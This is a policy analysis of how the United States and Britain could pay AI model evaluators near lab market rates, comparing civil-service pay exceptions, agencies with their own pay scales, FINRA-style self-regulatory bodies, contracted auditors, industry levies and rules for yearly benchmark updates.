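A 40 per cent discount on a $500,000 benchmark gives a senior engineer $300,000 a year, about $100,000 more than the General Schedule allows. To pay that, a government can make exceptions for some civil servants, set up an agency with its own pay scale, hand the work to a private body it supervises, or buy the work from outside evaluators.

| Route | Highest pay in the United States | What sets the pay |
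|---|---|---|
| Exceptions inside the civil service | About $292,300 in bills before Congress, $400,000 in a presidential memo | A ceiling |
| Agency with its own pay scale | Whatever Congress writes into the law | A ceiling or a benchmark |
| Supervised private body | No federal limit; one design assumes $1 million | The body's board |
| Outside evaluators | No federal limit on what they pay | The evaluators |

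A ceiling only sets the most a body may pay, so a body with a $300,000 ceiling might be paying much less. A benchmark determines actual pay by tying it to market pay, so public pay rises when market pay does.

### Exceptions inside the civil service

Since 2022, NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has been able to hire up to 15 scientific, engineering and professional experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the Vice President's official salary. That was $289,400 in 2025, and the 1 per cent federal raise for 2026 takes it to about $292,300. The power expires in August 2027.

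Three proposals from 2026 would copy or extend this exception. The most generous is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan dated 2 June. It would let the Commerce Secretary appoint any number of technical and professional staff to CAISI and pay them up to the Vice President's salary. It would also remove the 15-person limit and the expiry date from NIST's own power. However, the section on CAISI would lapse three years after enactment, so a recruit could not count on the salary for the four years that a lab's share grant usually lasts. As of June, the draft had no bill number.

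The U.S. House bill *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, has the same pay ceiling but allows only 15 such experts at the centre, which would have no regulatory powers. CAISI has about thirty staff, so the clause would cover about half of them. Paying all 15 the maximum would cost $4.4 million of the $20 million a year that the bill authorises. PRIA's page on the bill listed it as in committee with no recorded votes, and showed that the latest cosponsor joined on 14 July.

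On 26 February, U.S. Senator Todd Young and three colleagues from both parties introduced S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which went to the commerce committee. It would double NIST's 15 posts to 30 and extend the power to 30 December 2035, without changing the pay rate. The posts are for all of NIST, so CAISI would have to compete for them with every other laboratory there.

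Any of these proposals that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027, when its current term ends, will have to start again.

An agency that is allowed to pay more may still not do so. NIST already had its 15 higher-paid posts when it advertised for frontier evaluators in 2026, but it offered at most $197,200. It may have been keeping those posts for other people, but a pay benchmark would have given it a reason to explain that choice.

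Another exception, under a 1990 law on "critical position pay", already allows higher salaries. It lets agencies exceed the normal scale for posts that need an extremely high level of expertise. President Trump used it on 29 May 2026 in a White House memo, *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce*. The memo approves up to 400 posts in national security investment, with an emphasis on critical minerals such as rare earths, at base pay of up to $400,000. Rates must be "consistent with market comparability and national security urgency".

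No earlier administration had obtained a president's approval to set pay above $253,100, the top of the Executive Schedule, according to OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026). OPM expects agencies including the Commerce Department to use the new rate. The department could therefore pay a minerals financier $400,000 and a model evaluator at CAISI half as much.

CAISI could ask for similar treatment. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, can now approve salaries above $253,100 without going to the president, though he must first consult the White House budget office, as he explains in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026). The power covers any scientific or technical field, and his examples include senior cyber executives and advanced research leaders. To exceed $253,100, an agency must submit pay data for comparable public and private jobs,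 evidence that it has struggled to recruit, and the candidate's qualifications.

This is the closest the American civil service comes to a market benchmark for AI testers. But the agency assembles the data for one request at a time, and the rules don't specify which employers to count, whether to use the median, or how large a discount to take. Nor does the salary follow the market afterwards. The minerals memo has the same weakness, because its $400,000 limit applies equally to financiers, engineers and lawyers, whose market pay differs widely.

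Critical pay also has practical drawbacks. The law allows 800 such posts across government, and the minerals programme can take half of them. A hundred AI specialists would need at least a quarter of the rest. Agencies review each rate every year and can cut it without appeal if they warned the employee in advance. This removes some of the security that is supposed to make up for lower public pay. Agencies also have to find the money themselves, and CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for 25 people at $400,000.

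The table shows how large a benchmark each American ceiling could support at a 40 per cent discount.

| Ceiling | Amount in 2026 | Official with the same salary | Largest benchmark it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | Assistant secretary | $329,000 |
| Critical pay, ordinary limit | $253,100 | Cabinet secretary | $422,000 |
| The bills in Congress | $292,300 | Vice President | $487,000 |
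| Minerals memo | $400,000 | President | $667,000 |

Every ceiling matches the official salary of a political post, although the memo doesn't give that as the reason for its figure. None depends on what the labs pay. The Vice President's rate happens to be just below the $300,000 for a senior engineer, so it would be adequate for most staff today, but not if lab pay rose much faster than political salaries.

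Britain's exception, AISI's technical allowance, also has a ceiling and no benchmark.

### An agency with its own pay scale

Congress can exempt a whole agency from the General Schedule instead of individual posts. It lets the main financial regulators set their own pay this way and tells them to try to keep it comparable with one another's.

Congress has gone further for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that generates electricity. The law requires the TVA's board to base its pay plan on an annual survey of what similar jobs pay in private industry, publicly owned utilities and government. This benchmark has allowed the TVA to pay its chief executive several million dollars a year.

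An AI agency's founding law could do the same with an annual survey of matched jobs at frontier labs and large technology firms. To prevent arguments later, the law would have to state how the survey values shares and which point in the results is used to set pay. It could leave out the actual salaries, which would change every year.

Such a law would be hard to pass. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) considers a new independent agency the cleanest option but the hardest to get through Congress, and thinks it could take years to set up. Giving CAISI its own pay scale would be a smaller step. H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether CAISI should become an agency within the department and what extra authority it needs, which could include authority over pay.

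The labs also disagree about whether to use an agency or a private body. Google has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates US securities brokers, while Anthropic prefers a federal agency. The testers would be federal employees under Anthropic's approach, so the ordinary pay ceiling would apply unless Congress made an exception.

Anthropic offers alignment researchers in London a salary equivalent to $335,000 to $360,000. Before counting Anthropic's shares, a federal tester would earn 41 to 45 per cent less at the General Schedule maximum and 13 to 19 per cent less at the Vice President's rate. An agency could therefore have trouble hiring from the company that supports it. There are good reasons to prefer a public regulator, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic wants a weak one. But its proposal would be much stronger with a pay clause, and lobbying for one would cost the company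 little.

### A supervised private body

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. Its employees aren't civil servants, so federal pay scales don't apply to them. An SRO for AI could pay salaries of $300,000 or $1 million without an exception, provided the supervising agency approved its budget.

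In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Passing the body's tests could later become a condition of selling in the United States. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need a great deal of computing power and "world-class technical talent".

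The proposal depends heavily on that talent. Hassabis wants the body to develop its tests with the labs at first, but eventually to write its own and keep them secret so that labs can't train their models to pass. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. People who can do this work are likely to have offers from the labs. The proposal has a source of money for high pay but no rule for setting it, since Hassabis names no salary, comparators or discount.

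Thomas, who has worked at the White House budget office, uses roughly $1 million a year as the benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer. Full-time staff would answer to the SRO's board, while people on loan from the labs would help the committees that draft rules. A levy on computing providers would pay for it all.

Thomas doesn't explain where the $1 million comes from. It looks high for a typical engineer, who would receive about $624,000 a year with a $350,000 salary and an average Anthropic share grant from the summer of 2026. It may be low for a leading researcher, since OpenAI's average stock compensation alone was projected to exceed it. Thomas also doesn't apply a discount for public service; a 40 per cent discount would reduce the salary to $600,000. His figure is a reasonable warning about cost, but it isn't a benchmark that could be updated next year.

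Congress could write a pay benchmark into the law that creates a private body. When it set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise auditors, it told the board to set staff pay at a level comparable to that of similar private-sector jobs. This requirement is looser than the TVA's annual survey, but it makes private-sector pay the standard.

A private body would still leave government with part of the pay problem. In Thomas's design, CAISI's pre-release testing of frontier models would become part of the supervising agency's core, and that agency could stay in the Commerce Department. The testers would still be civil servants. They might earn $197,200 while supervising an organisation that pays its engineers $1 million and would be an obvious next employer for them. The agency would need its own pay exception.

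The private route could start sooner. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, which permits some cooperation between competing companies, to sponsor a voluntary version before Congress acts. That body could offer market pay from its first day, but it would still need a statute to make its rules binding.

### Would Congress let a civil servant earn $1 million?

Thomas accepts that Congress could let an ordinary regulator set its own pay, but argues that in practice Congress "does not write statutes allowing civil servants to earn $1 million", and that an SRO is therefore the realistic choice.

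The minerals memo doesn't disprove this, because $400,000 is well short of $1 million and the memo came from the president. But Trump was using a law that Congress passed, which sets no dollar limit on what a president can approve, and his administration chose the $400,000 limit. OPM could approve $1 million for an AI evaluator if the market data supported it, although it has given no sign that it would.

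The TVA is a better counterexample, since Congress did write its statute and a federal employee has earned far more than $1 million under it. But the TVA sells electricity, and Thomas is mainly concerned with regulators. On a narrow reading, he is right about what Congress has usually done for regulators, but this looks like a practice Congress could change.

An oversight body probably doesn't need to pay $1 million. If staff accept a 40 per cent discount, a $400,000 salary is enough for people who could earn up to $667,000 at a company, which is well above the senior engineer's pay. Compared with Thomas's figure of $1 million, the discount is 60 per cent, still within the range of 35 to 65 per cent that staff at METR and AISI appear to accept. If OPM treated AI testers as it treats minerals financiers, pay would be a weak reason to prefer a private body. Thomas's other reasons, such as faster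 rule-writing and distance from the president, would still need a separate answer.

The memo shows that the government can offer $400,000, but not that good people will accept it. Northey (2026), in *Trump ups ante for recruiting feds who can secure critical minerals*, warned that attracting experts from Wall Street would not be easy even at that salary. The number of posts agencies fill, and where the recruits come from, would be useful evidence for anyone designing a similar scheme for AI.

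According to OPM, the minerals recruits will also be able to take leave from a private employer, work full time for the government and keep their deferred compensation. An AI body probably couldn't offer its testers the same arrangement, because a lab engineer who kept unvested shares would have the conflict of interest that forced share sales are meant to prevent, as well as a job waiting at the lab. A $400,000 salary would therefore be less attractive to a lab engineer than to a financier who can keep deferred pay.

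### What became of the FINRA-style plan

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the private route seemed close to becoming policy. In July, *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, a Bloomberg report by Eastland and Cook, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

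The SEC was a natural choice because it supervises FINRA. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations (SROs). That seems too strong, because similar bodies for futures trading and the electricity grid answer to other agencies. Thomas doubts the SEC is suitable, because it lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. It would have to hire for those skills as well.

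The White House then circulated a draft executive order to create an AI self-regulatory body, but the effort stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Supporters were still arguing for such a body in September.

The administration then chose a lighter approach. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the approach "self-policing". Under the accord, these promises could become law "over time".

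By early December 2026, the FINRA-style plan had not produced a regulator, and the White House had put its effort into company-hired auditors instead. After a meeting on 3 December with the six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the White House announced that they would hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies' board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027. The announced milestones include no new regulator.

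Kupor's appointment to lead a new AI policy group could still matter for pay. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Kupor is one of the four officials leading the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump created in October to coordinate AI policy. The group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. Trump has repeatedly rejected broader AI regulation, but higher pay for CAISI's testers wouldn't require any, and Kupor can already approve it if the Commerce Department asks.

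### Buying the work from outside evaluators

The accord's use of auditors is a version of the fourth route, in which outside organisations such as METR do the testing and set their own staff's pay. Contracts with these evaluators normally contain no pay benchmark. The buyer agrees a price for the work, and competition for staff affects that price indirectly.

The Great American AI Act draft would make this route more formal. CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers and assess how well they manage catastrophic risks. It would set the auditors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review their findings, and suspend or revoke licences. The audit provisions that describe CAISI's role include no rule on what the auditors pay their staff. Whether auditors can be independent of companies that pay them is a funding question that applies to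 this route as much as to an industry-funded SRO.

If the government itself buys the testing, a limit on pay can apply again. Under contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs, federal law caps how much of each employee's pay the government will cover. The cap was $646,000 in 2024 and rises with an index of employment costs. Agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. Taxpayers can therefore already pay for a contractor's engineer who earns well above the president's salary, while a civil servant doing the same work can earn at most $197,200.

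An agency can pay outsiders to run a test, but someone on the public payroll has to judge whether the test was any good and decide what to do about a bad result. S. 3952 would make this explicit for AI work. Contractors, consultants and fellows would have to certify that they will not perform inherently governmental functions, and each agency's inspector general would check every year who they are and who pays them.

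That job needs fewer people than running every test, but they have to be good enough to challenge a well-paid auditor. The 15 expert posts in H.R. 9363 are too few for a body that does all its own testing, but they might be enough for one that buys most of it. Paying 15 experts the maximum rate would leave over half of CAISI's current $10 million budget for contracts and other costs.

### Officials who earn more than the head of government

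A government engineer on market pay could earn more than the US president, whose salary is $400,000, or the British prime minister, who is entitled to about £175,000. Voters may resent this, especially if their own wages are stagnant. Their resentment could hurt the oversight body when it most needs public support, such as when it delays a popular product and the company's allies look for reasons to attack it.

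This instinct is strong enough in American law that Congress generally caps even the total pay of doctors who treat veterans at the president's salary. In 2020 President Trump removed the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), mainly over the outsourcing of jobs, and called its chief executive's pay of about $8 million ridiculous. The chief executive kept the job, so a legal benchmark can survive this kind of attack. But an agency that relies on the White House for its budget would be more exposed than the TVA, a power company with its own income.

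One reply is that a political leader's salary is a poor guide to what it costs to hire an engineer. Presidents get a house, a large staff and lucrative opportunities afterwards, and people don't run for the office because of the pay. Congress also hasn't raised the president's salary since 2001, so inflation makes a pay ceiling tied to it stricter every year without anyone deciding that it should be. If the salary had risen with inflation, it would now be over $700,000.

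Supporters can also point out that some public officials already earn more than the prime minister. The governor of the Bank of England receives more than twice as much. This is a good argument for paying one director above the prime minister's salary, but a weaker one for an oversight body that might have dozens of people above it.

Moving the staff to a private body takes their salaries off the public payroll, and if industry funds the body, taxpayers don't pay them directly. This may not satisfy critics, though. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports an SRO for AI, but mentions an earlier Examiner article that attacked such bodies as opaque and unaccountable. An engineer earning $1 million at a private regulator with legal powers could be just as unpopular as one earning $400,000 at a public agency.

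For an American body, the simplest answer is that most of this pay is below the president's $400,000. The senior engineer would earn $300,000. In the invented scale for 100 technical staff, only the ten principals would earn more than the president, and with the graduated discount not even they would.

Britain has less room, because $300,000 is about £224,000 and the prime minister earns much less than the president. If ministers capped pay at the prime minister's salary, a senior engineer at AISI could receive £175,000, which is 53 per cent below the £373,000 benchmark but still £30,000 above the top of AISI's present scale.

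## Deciding who sets, funds and revises the benchmark

Choices about comparators, shares and the discount can change a senior engineer's pay by more than $100,000 a year, so it matters who makes them. The candidates are the oversight body's board, a finance ministry, an independent pay commission, and legislators who write a formula into law.

| Setter | Information behind the decision | Interest in the result | Usual failure |
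|---|---|---|---|
| The body's own board | Which posts are hard to fill and where leavers go | Better staff, and perhaps higher pay for itself | Pay drifts upwards, or critics suspect that it does |
| Finance ministry | What the government can afford and what other departments pay | Savings, and fewer claims from other public staff | Pay stands still while the market moves |
| Independent commission | Surveys, and experience of other professions | Very little | It works slowly, and ministers may ignore its advice |
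| Formula in statute | What legislators knew when they wrote it | None after it becomes law | The comparators go out of date, or politicians suspend it |

### Who should set it?

Britain divides the job between the AI Security Institute and the ministries above it. The institute's 2026 advert for a pay and reward lead puts one official in charge of its pay evidence and market benchmarking, and of preparing proposals on senior pay cases. This official only makes recommendations, "within agreed parameters", and has to work with the parent department and the rest of government, so the person who knows most about lab pay will have little power to act on it. The advert lists experience of pay policy as desirable rather than essential.

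A finance ministry has good reasons to resist what such an official might recommend. It knows that raising 100 technical staff to $300,000 would cost £12 million a year, but it can't observe the flaws in a model that go unnoticed because a researcher wasn't hired. Engineers in other departments may also ask for the same raise. These are proper concerns for a treasury, but they have no bearing on what the market rate for testers is.

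FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers, leaves the decision to its own board and tries to control the conflict of interest. In its annual report for 2025, FINRA (2026) says that a committee of only the board's public members recommends the chief executive's pay and approves that of the executives just below. The committee hires a pay consultant who reports to it alone and does no other significant work for FINRA. For most jobs, FINRA uses surveys from large consulting firms. It compares its pay mainly with that of a broad range of financial companies, because it recruits from them and loses staff to them, and adds technology and legal employers where relevant.

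The resulting pay is generous. Robert Cook, the chief executive, received a $1.1 million salary and $2.51 million in incentive pay in 2026, which together are about nine times the US president's salary. The chief information officer received $1.6 million. FINRA says its pay policy may make up for having no shares to grant, which probably helps explain why incentive pay is 70 per cent of Cook's total.

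An AI oversight body could copy the committee and the consultant's terms, but it should publish more than FINRA does. The committee's report describes the kinds of employer in its peer group for executives without naming them, and it gives no target percentile or discount, so outsiders can't recalculate anyone's pay. This secrecy may add to resentment among the firms that pay FINRA's fees. According to InvestmentNews' *Finra employees saw a 4.7% comp bump in 2023* (2024), FINRA's pay has always bothered these firms, even though the average employee received $233,500 in pay and benefits that year, far less than the executives did.

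The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US auditors, has firmer legal support for high pay. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, calls for its employees and agents to receive pay "comparable to private sector" jobs, but that clause does not mention the five board members. In practice the members could set their own salaries, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2005), a free-market think tank, complained about this when the chairman earned $556,000.

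The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget, and Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, agreed with the critics. He voted against the 2008 budget because it raised board members' pay by 3.3 per cent. In charts in the SEC's *2007 Salary Comparisons* (2007), he compared their raises unfavourably with other cost-of-living adjustments. From 2009 the chair's salary stayed at $672,676 and the other members' at $546,891.

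Atkins came back as SEC chairman in 2025 and announced in July that the commission would look at the pay of PCAOB board members. In October the members proposed a 20 per cent cut, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). The SEC responded to the draft budget on 26 November. On 19 December the members voted unanimously to cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent, to about $323,000, and the other members' pay by 42 per cent, to about $317,000, according to Ho's *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (2025). The SEC approved the budget on 22 January in its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026).

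Formally, the board cut its own pay, but it did so under pressure from the agency that controls its budget. The private-sector clause did not protect the members. Saving money can't have been the main reason, because the pay cuts made up only about $1.3 million of the $37.6 million budget reduction. Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, called the budget an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission.

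Board member Kara Stein defended the pay clause as essential for regulating a complex profession, and King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* quotes a member's concern about keeping talented staff and attracting future leaders. The SEC had little trouble filling the seats. On 30 January the SEC (2026) appointed a new chairman, who had retired from the accounting firm EY after forty years, and three other members, including the head of the federal credit union regulator and a White House budget official. Atkins praised them for accepting pay closer to "the ethos of public service". A retired partner can afford that more easily than a mid-career inspector, so we can learn little about recruiting staff from the appointments. Most PCAOB staff kept their salaries, although the highest paid took cuts, and the board's 2026 budget included money for consultants to review its pay strategy,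 according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*.

The PCAOB's budget is still shrinking. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, down from $362.1 million, and again needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

A precise formula would be harder to dispute than the word "comparable", but politicians can suspend a formula too. In 1990 Congress passed a law to bring General Schedule pay to within 5 per cent of non-federal pay over nine years. The law also let the president substitute a smaller raise in an emergency or when the economy was in serious trouble. Presidents have used this power in most years since, including years when the economy was doing well, and the gap never closed. A formula that names the companies to compare against also goes out of date quickly in AI. A list from 2020 would have left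 out Anthropic, which started in 2021.

An independent commission can update the list, and its members don't receive the pay they set. Most British pay review bodies only advise, and ministers sometimes reject their advice. In 2014 the government rejected a recommendation to give all NHS staff in England a 1 per cent raise. The body that sets the pay of members of Parliament makes binding decisions, and in 2015 it gave MPs a 10 per cent raise that the prime minister opposed.

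The best arrangement is probably to divide the decisions among the law, a commission and the finance ministry. The law would fix the type of comparators, the use of the median, the method of valuing shares and the starting discount. The commission would run the survey and announce a binding benchmark for board members as well as staff. The finance ministry would control the total budget. If the benchmark rose and the ministry refused to increase the budget, the body would have to employ fewer people, since $30 million pays for 100 engineers at $300,000 but only about 90 at $330,000. A government could still underfund the body, but it would have to defend a smaller testing team in public, which is harder than quietly letting salaries fall behind.

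### Charging the industry

Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI. A levy on frontier labs would make higher salaries easier to defend, and the labs could easily afford it. Even if OpenAI alone had paid a $100 million levy, it would have been 0.8 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), so some of the companies might welcome a levy.

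Legislators could divide the levy equally between labs, which is simple but would burden the smallest labs most. They could divide it by revenue, although a new lab with a dangerous model may have little. Computing power used in training would be a better guide to how much testing a lab's models need, but the labs would have to disclose it.

All these versions rely on very few payers. The Washington Examiner article on a FINRA for AI notes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might begin with a handful. If five labs shared the cost equally, one lab could hold up a fifth of the budget by disputing its bill in court.

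Thomas would instead charge computing providers, who would pass the cost on to their customers, including people who run foreign or freely downloadable models on American infrastructure. No single developer would therefore have much leverage. The oversight body would set its own budget, subject to its supervisor's approval. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum for the charge, as percentages of spending on computing.

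If computing spending were $200 billion a year and the bounds were 0.03 and 0.08 per cent, the body could raise between $60 million and $160 million a year. If spending doubled, the minimum would rise to $120 million whether or not the body needed it, so the law should also include a maximum in dollars. The charge would also spread the cost less widely than it seems to, because Google and Amazon both sell computing power, and Google also builds frontier models while Amazon has invested in Anthropic.

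The PCAOB already has a similar arrangement. Most of its money comes from public companies and brokers, whose audits it oversees, rather than from the audit firms it inspects. That protects it from the audit firms, but the government can still restrict its spending. The White House budget office decided that automatic federal spending cuts apply to the PCAOB, so the board had to set aside $20.6 million in 2026 even though the money doesn't come from taxpayers.

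Fines should not pay for salaries, because staff would then gain by finding more violations. FINRA collected $77.6 million in fines in 2025, but its pay decisions don't depend on them. It also leaves fines out of its budgeted income, so it can meet its budget goals without imposing any (FINRA, 2026).

The benchmark also needs a rule for unspent money. FINRA gave its member firms $150 million in rebates in 2025. If an AI regulator returned unspent salary money to the labs, they would profit whenever it failed to fill a post. Putting the money into a reserve would be better.

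### The credit-rating objection

The main argument against industry funding is that it will lead to capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. An agency that gave too many low ratings could lose customers to a rival, and agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

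The comparison fits company-hired auditors, such as those in the White House accord, better than it fits a compulsory levy. A lab that dislikes an auditor's report can hire a different auditor the next year, but it can't withhold the levy or switch regulators. It could still lobby for a smaller levy, though, and people who work for an industry-funded body may think of the industry as their customer.

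Nguyen and colleagues don't think a majority of public members on the board is enough protection. They cite concerns about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board slowly moves away from public priorities. They would let the labs pay for shared testing tools, but would allow only neutral, non-industry money to fund defining what counts as safe.

This would put the people who write the standards on a different budget from some of their colleagues. If Congress funded them and they were civil servants, their pay could be subject to the $197,200 ceiling while people who build test equipment earned market salaries. Unless the same benchmark covered both groups, the staff with the most sensitive job would also be the worst paid.

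Other critics reject the private body itself. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create a new expert agency instead of relying on quick fixes, and to give it wider powers over competition and data. Industry could still fund such an agency. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a public body funded by the firms it regulates, and America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget in fees.

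The Cato Institute objects to putting so much power in one private organisation. It suggests several specialised bodies, each under an existing federal agency. One might test models for cyber risks and another for biological risks. Competition between evaluators could improve their methods, but Cato acknowledges that companies might look for the most lenient one, which would bring back the credit-rating problem. The bodies would also compete for testers, so they would need a shared pay benchmark to avoid bidding up salaries.

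Supporters of industry funding reply that capture is a risk under any system. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an earlier version of the self-regulatory proposal, points out that technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and argues that a formal process that includes government and outsiders would be better. Thomas would give independent board members two or three more seats than industry. Candidates would need majority support from both groups, and the supervising agency could veto them.

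These are reasonable safeguards, but the levy's legal form probably matters more. A levy that labs must pay, at a rate they can't negotiate each year, gives them much less control than voluntary contributions would. The Washington Examiner article proposes that any compulsory scheme should expire after five years unless Congress renews it. That would let Congress close a captured body, but it would also give the labs a date to lobby towards and make it harder to promise staff deferred pay.

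### A rule for yearly changes

The commission also needs a rule for updating pay, because a survey taken during a boom could otherwise lock in salaries that the body can't afford later. A simple version has four steps:

1. Find this year's median total compensation for the matched job, with shares at grant-date value.
2. Average it with the figures for the previous two years.
3. Subtract the public-service discount.
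4. Move pay to the result, but by no more than 10 per cent in one year.

Suppose the senior lab engineer has a $400,000 salary and $100,000 a year in shares, and the benchmark has been $500,000 for three years. With a 40 per cent discount, public pay is $300,000. Lab share prices triple in the first year, halve in the second and then stay the same.

If the labs kept the dollar value of new grants at $100,000, they would give out fewer shares and the benchmark would not change. The table is based on the harder case, in which they keep granting the same number of shares.

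| Year | Share prices | Benchmark | Three-year average | Average less 40% | Pay under the rule | Pay with no smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $500,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 | Triple | $700,000 | $567,000 | $340,000 | $330,000 | $420,000 |
| 2 | Halve | $550,000 | $583,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 | $330,000 |
| 3 | No change | $550,000 | $600,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 | $330,000 |
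| 4 | No change | $550,000 | $550,000 | $330,000 | $330,000 | $330,000 |

For 100 staff, the rule cuts the first-year increase from $12 million to $3 million. But it also makes pay slower to follow the market, so pay rises by 6 per cent in the year that share prices halve, and in the third year it is $30,000 higher than the current market would justify.

Averaging does most of the smoothing here, but the 10 per cent limit matters more when shares make up more of the package. If the same $500,000 consisted of $200,000 in salary and $300,000 in shares, unsmoothed pay would jump to $660,000 and then fall to $390,000. In the third year, pay would reach $480,000 with averaging alone and $399,000 with both averaging and the limit.

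If lab pay keeps rising quickly, the limit will make regulators' pay fall further behind. After five years of 20 per cent increases, the $500,000 benchmark would be $1.24 million, while pay under the rule would be $469,000. The discount would have grown from 40 to 62 per cent without anyone deciding to increase it. The law could require the commission to review the limit whenever the actual discount passes 50 per cent, which would happen in the second year of this example.

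The delay also affects funding, because a crash in AI would probably reduce spending on computing, and so the income from Thomas's charge, just as the average was still pushing salaries up. A reserve could cover the shortfall. FINRA holds about $1.45 billion in bonds and shares, but an AI oversight body would do better to hold only government bonds. Technology shares would lose value when the body most needed the money, and they would give it a stake in the companies it oversees.

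### Should pay ever fall?

In the fourth year of the example, the rule cuts pay from $360,000 to $330,000. The case for allowing the cut is that a benchmark that can only rise doesn't follow the market. One boom would raise public salaries permanently, so the finance ministry would have good reason to oppose every increase.

However, employers rarely cut pay, even in recessions. For *Why Wages Don't Fall during a Recession* (1999), the economist Truman Bewley interviewed more than 300 business people, union leaders and others in the north-eastern United States. Employers told him they avoided pay cuts mainly because cuts damage morale and drive away good workers. During an AI slump, an oversight body's staff would have fewer outside offers, but they would still have mortgages based on their old salaries.

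A compromise is to freeze pay for existing staff and offer new recruits the lower rate. If the benchmark grew by 3 per cent a year, the $330,000 rate would reach $360,000 in about three years. Until then, new recruits would earn less than colleagues doing the same work, which could cause resentment and, in Britain, equal pay claims. For 100 staff, a freeze would also cost up to $3 million a year more than a cut. That seems worth paying to avoid cutting the whole testing team's pay.

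But a freeze needs an end date. By the time the PCAOB's members took their pay cuts, they had gone 16 years without a raise, and their salaries had lost about a third of their value to inflation.

### When overseers' pay depends on the labs

A benchmark based on the labs' pay gives every official a small stake in the labs' success. The PCAOB's founding law forbids board members to share in an audit firm's profits, and lets them receive retirement payments from a former firm only if the amounts are fixed. A benchmark that rises with the labs' share grants creates a much weaker financial interest than profit sharing, but it affects everyone at the oversight body, and officials can't sell that interest as they could sell shares.

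The stake is small under the rule for yearly changes. If bad test results cut all the labs' share prices by 10 per cent, and the value of new grants fell by the same percentage, the benchmark would fall by $10,000. The senior engineer's pay would be $2,000 lower in the first year and $6,000 lower by the third, while the engineer who kept 27,800 Anthropic shares would lose about $231,000 at once. Using grant-date values does the most to keep the stake small, because a benchmark that counted the later value of old grants would make it many times larger.

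A broad set of comparators can remove the stake altogether. In the invented example with three labs and four large technology firms, the median is £330,000 and all three labs pay more than that, so the median would stay the same even if their pay doubled. The benchmark could therefore fail to reflect a real rise in what the labs offer testers, so the body should keep checking how many candidates turn down its job offers.

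Labs could also raise pay deliberately to strain their regulator's budget. If three labs each employed 50 people in the matched job and gave them all an extra $100,000 a year, the labs would spend another $15 million a year. With a labs-only benchmark and a 40 per cent discount, 100 public staff would eventually cost another $6 million a year. Averaging would limit the first year's increase to $2 million, and the broad set of comparators would prevent any increase if all the labs already paid more than the median.

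Labs seem unlikely to spend $15 million on this, especially if a levy also made them pay for the public raises. Giving the survey misleading figures or no longer taking part would be cheaper. The commission can check the figures against company accounts, and the law can require labs to respond.

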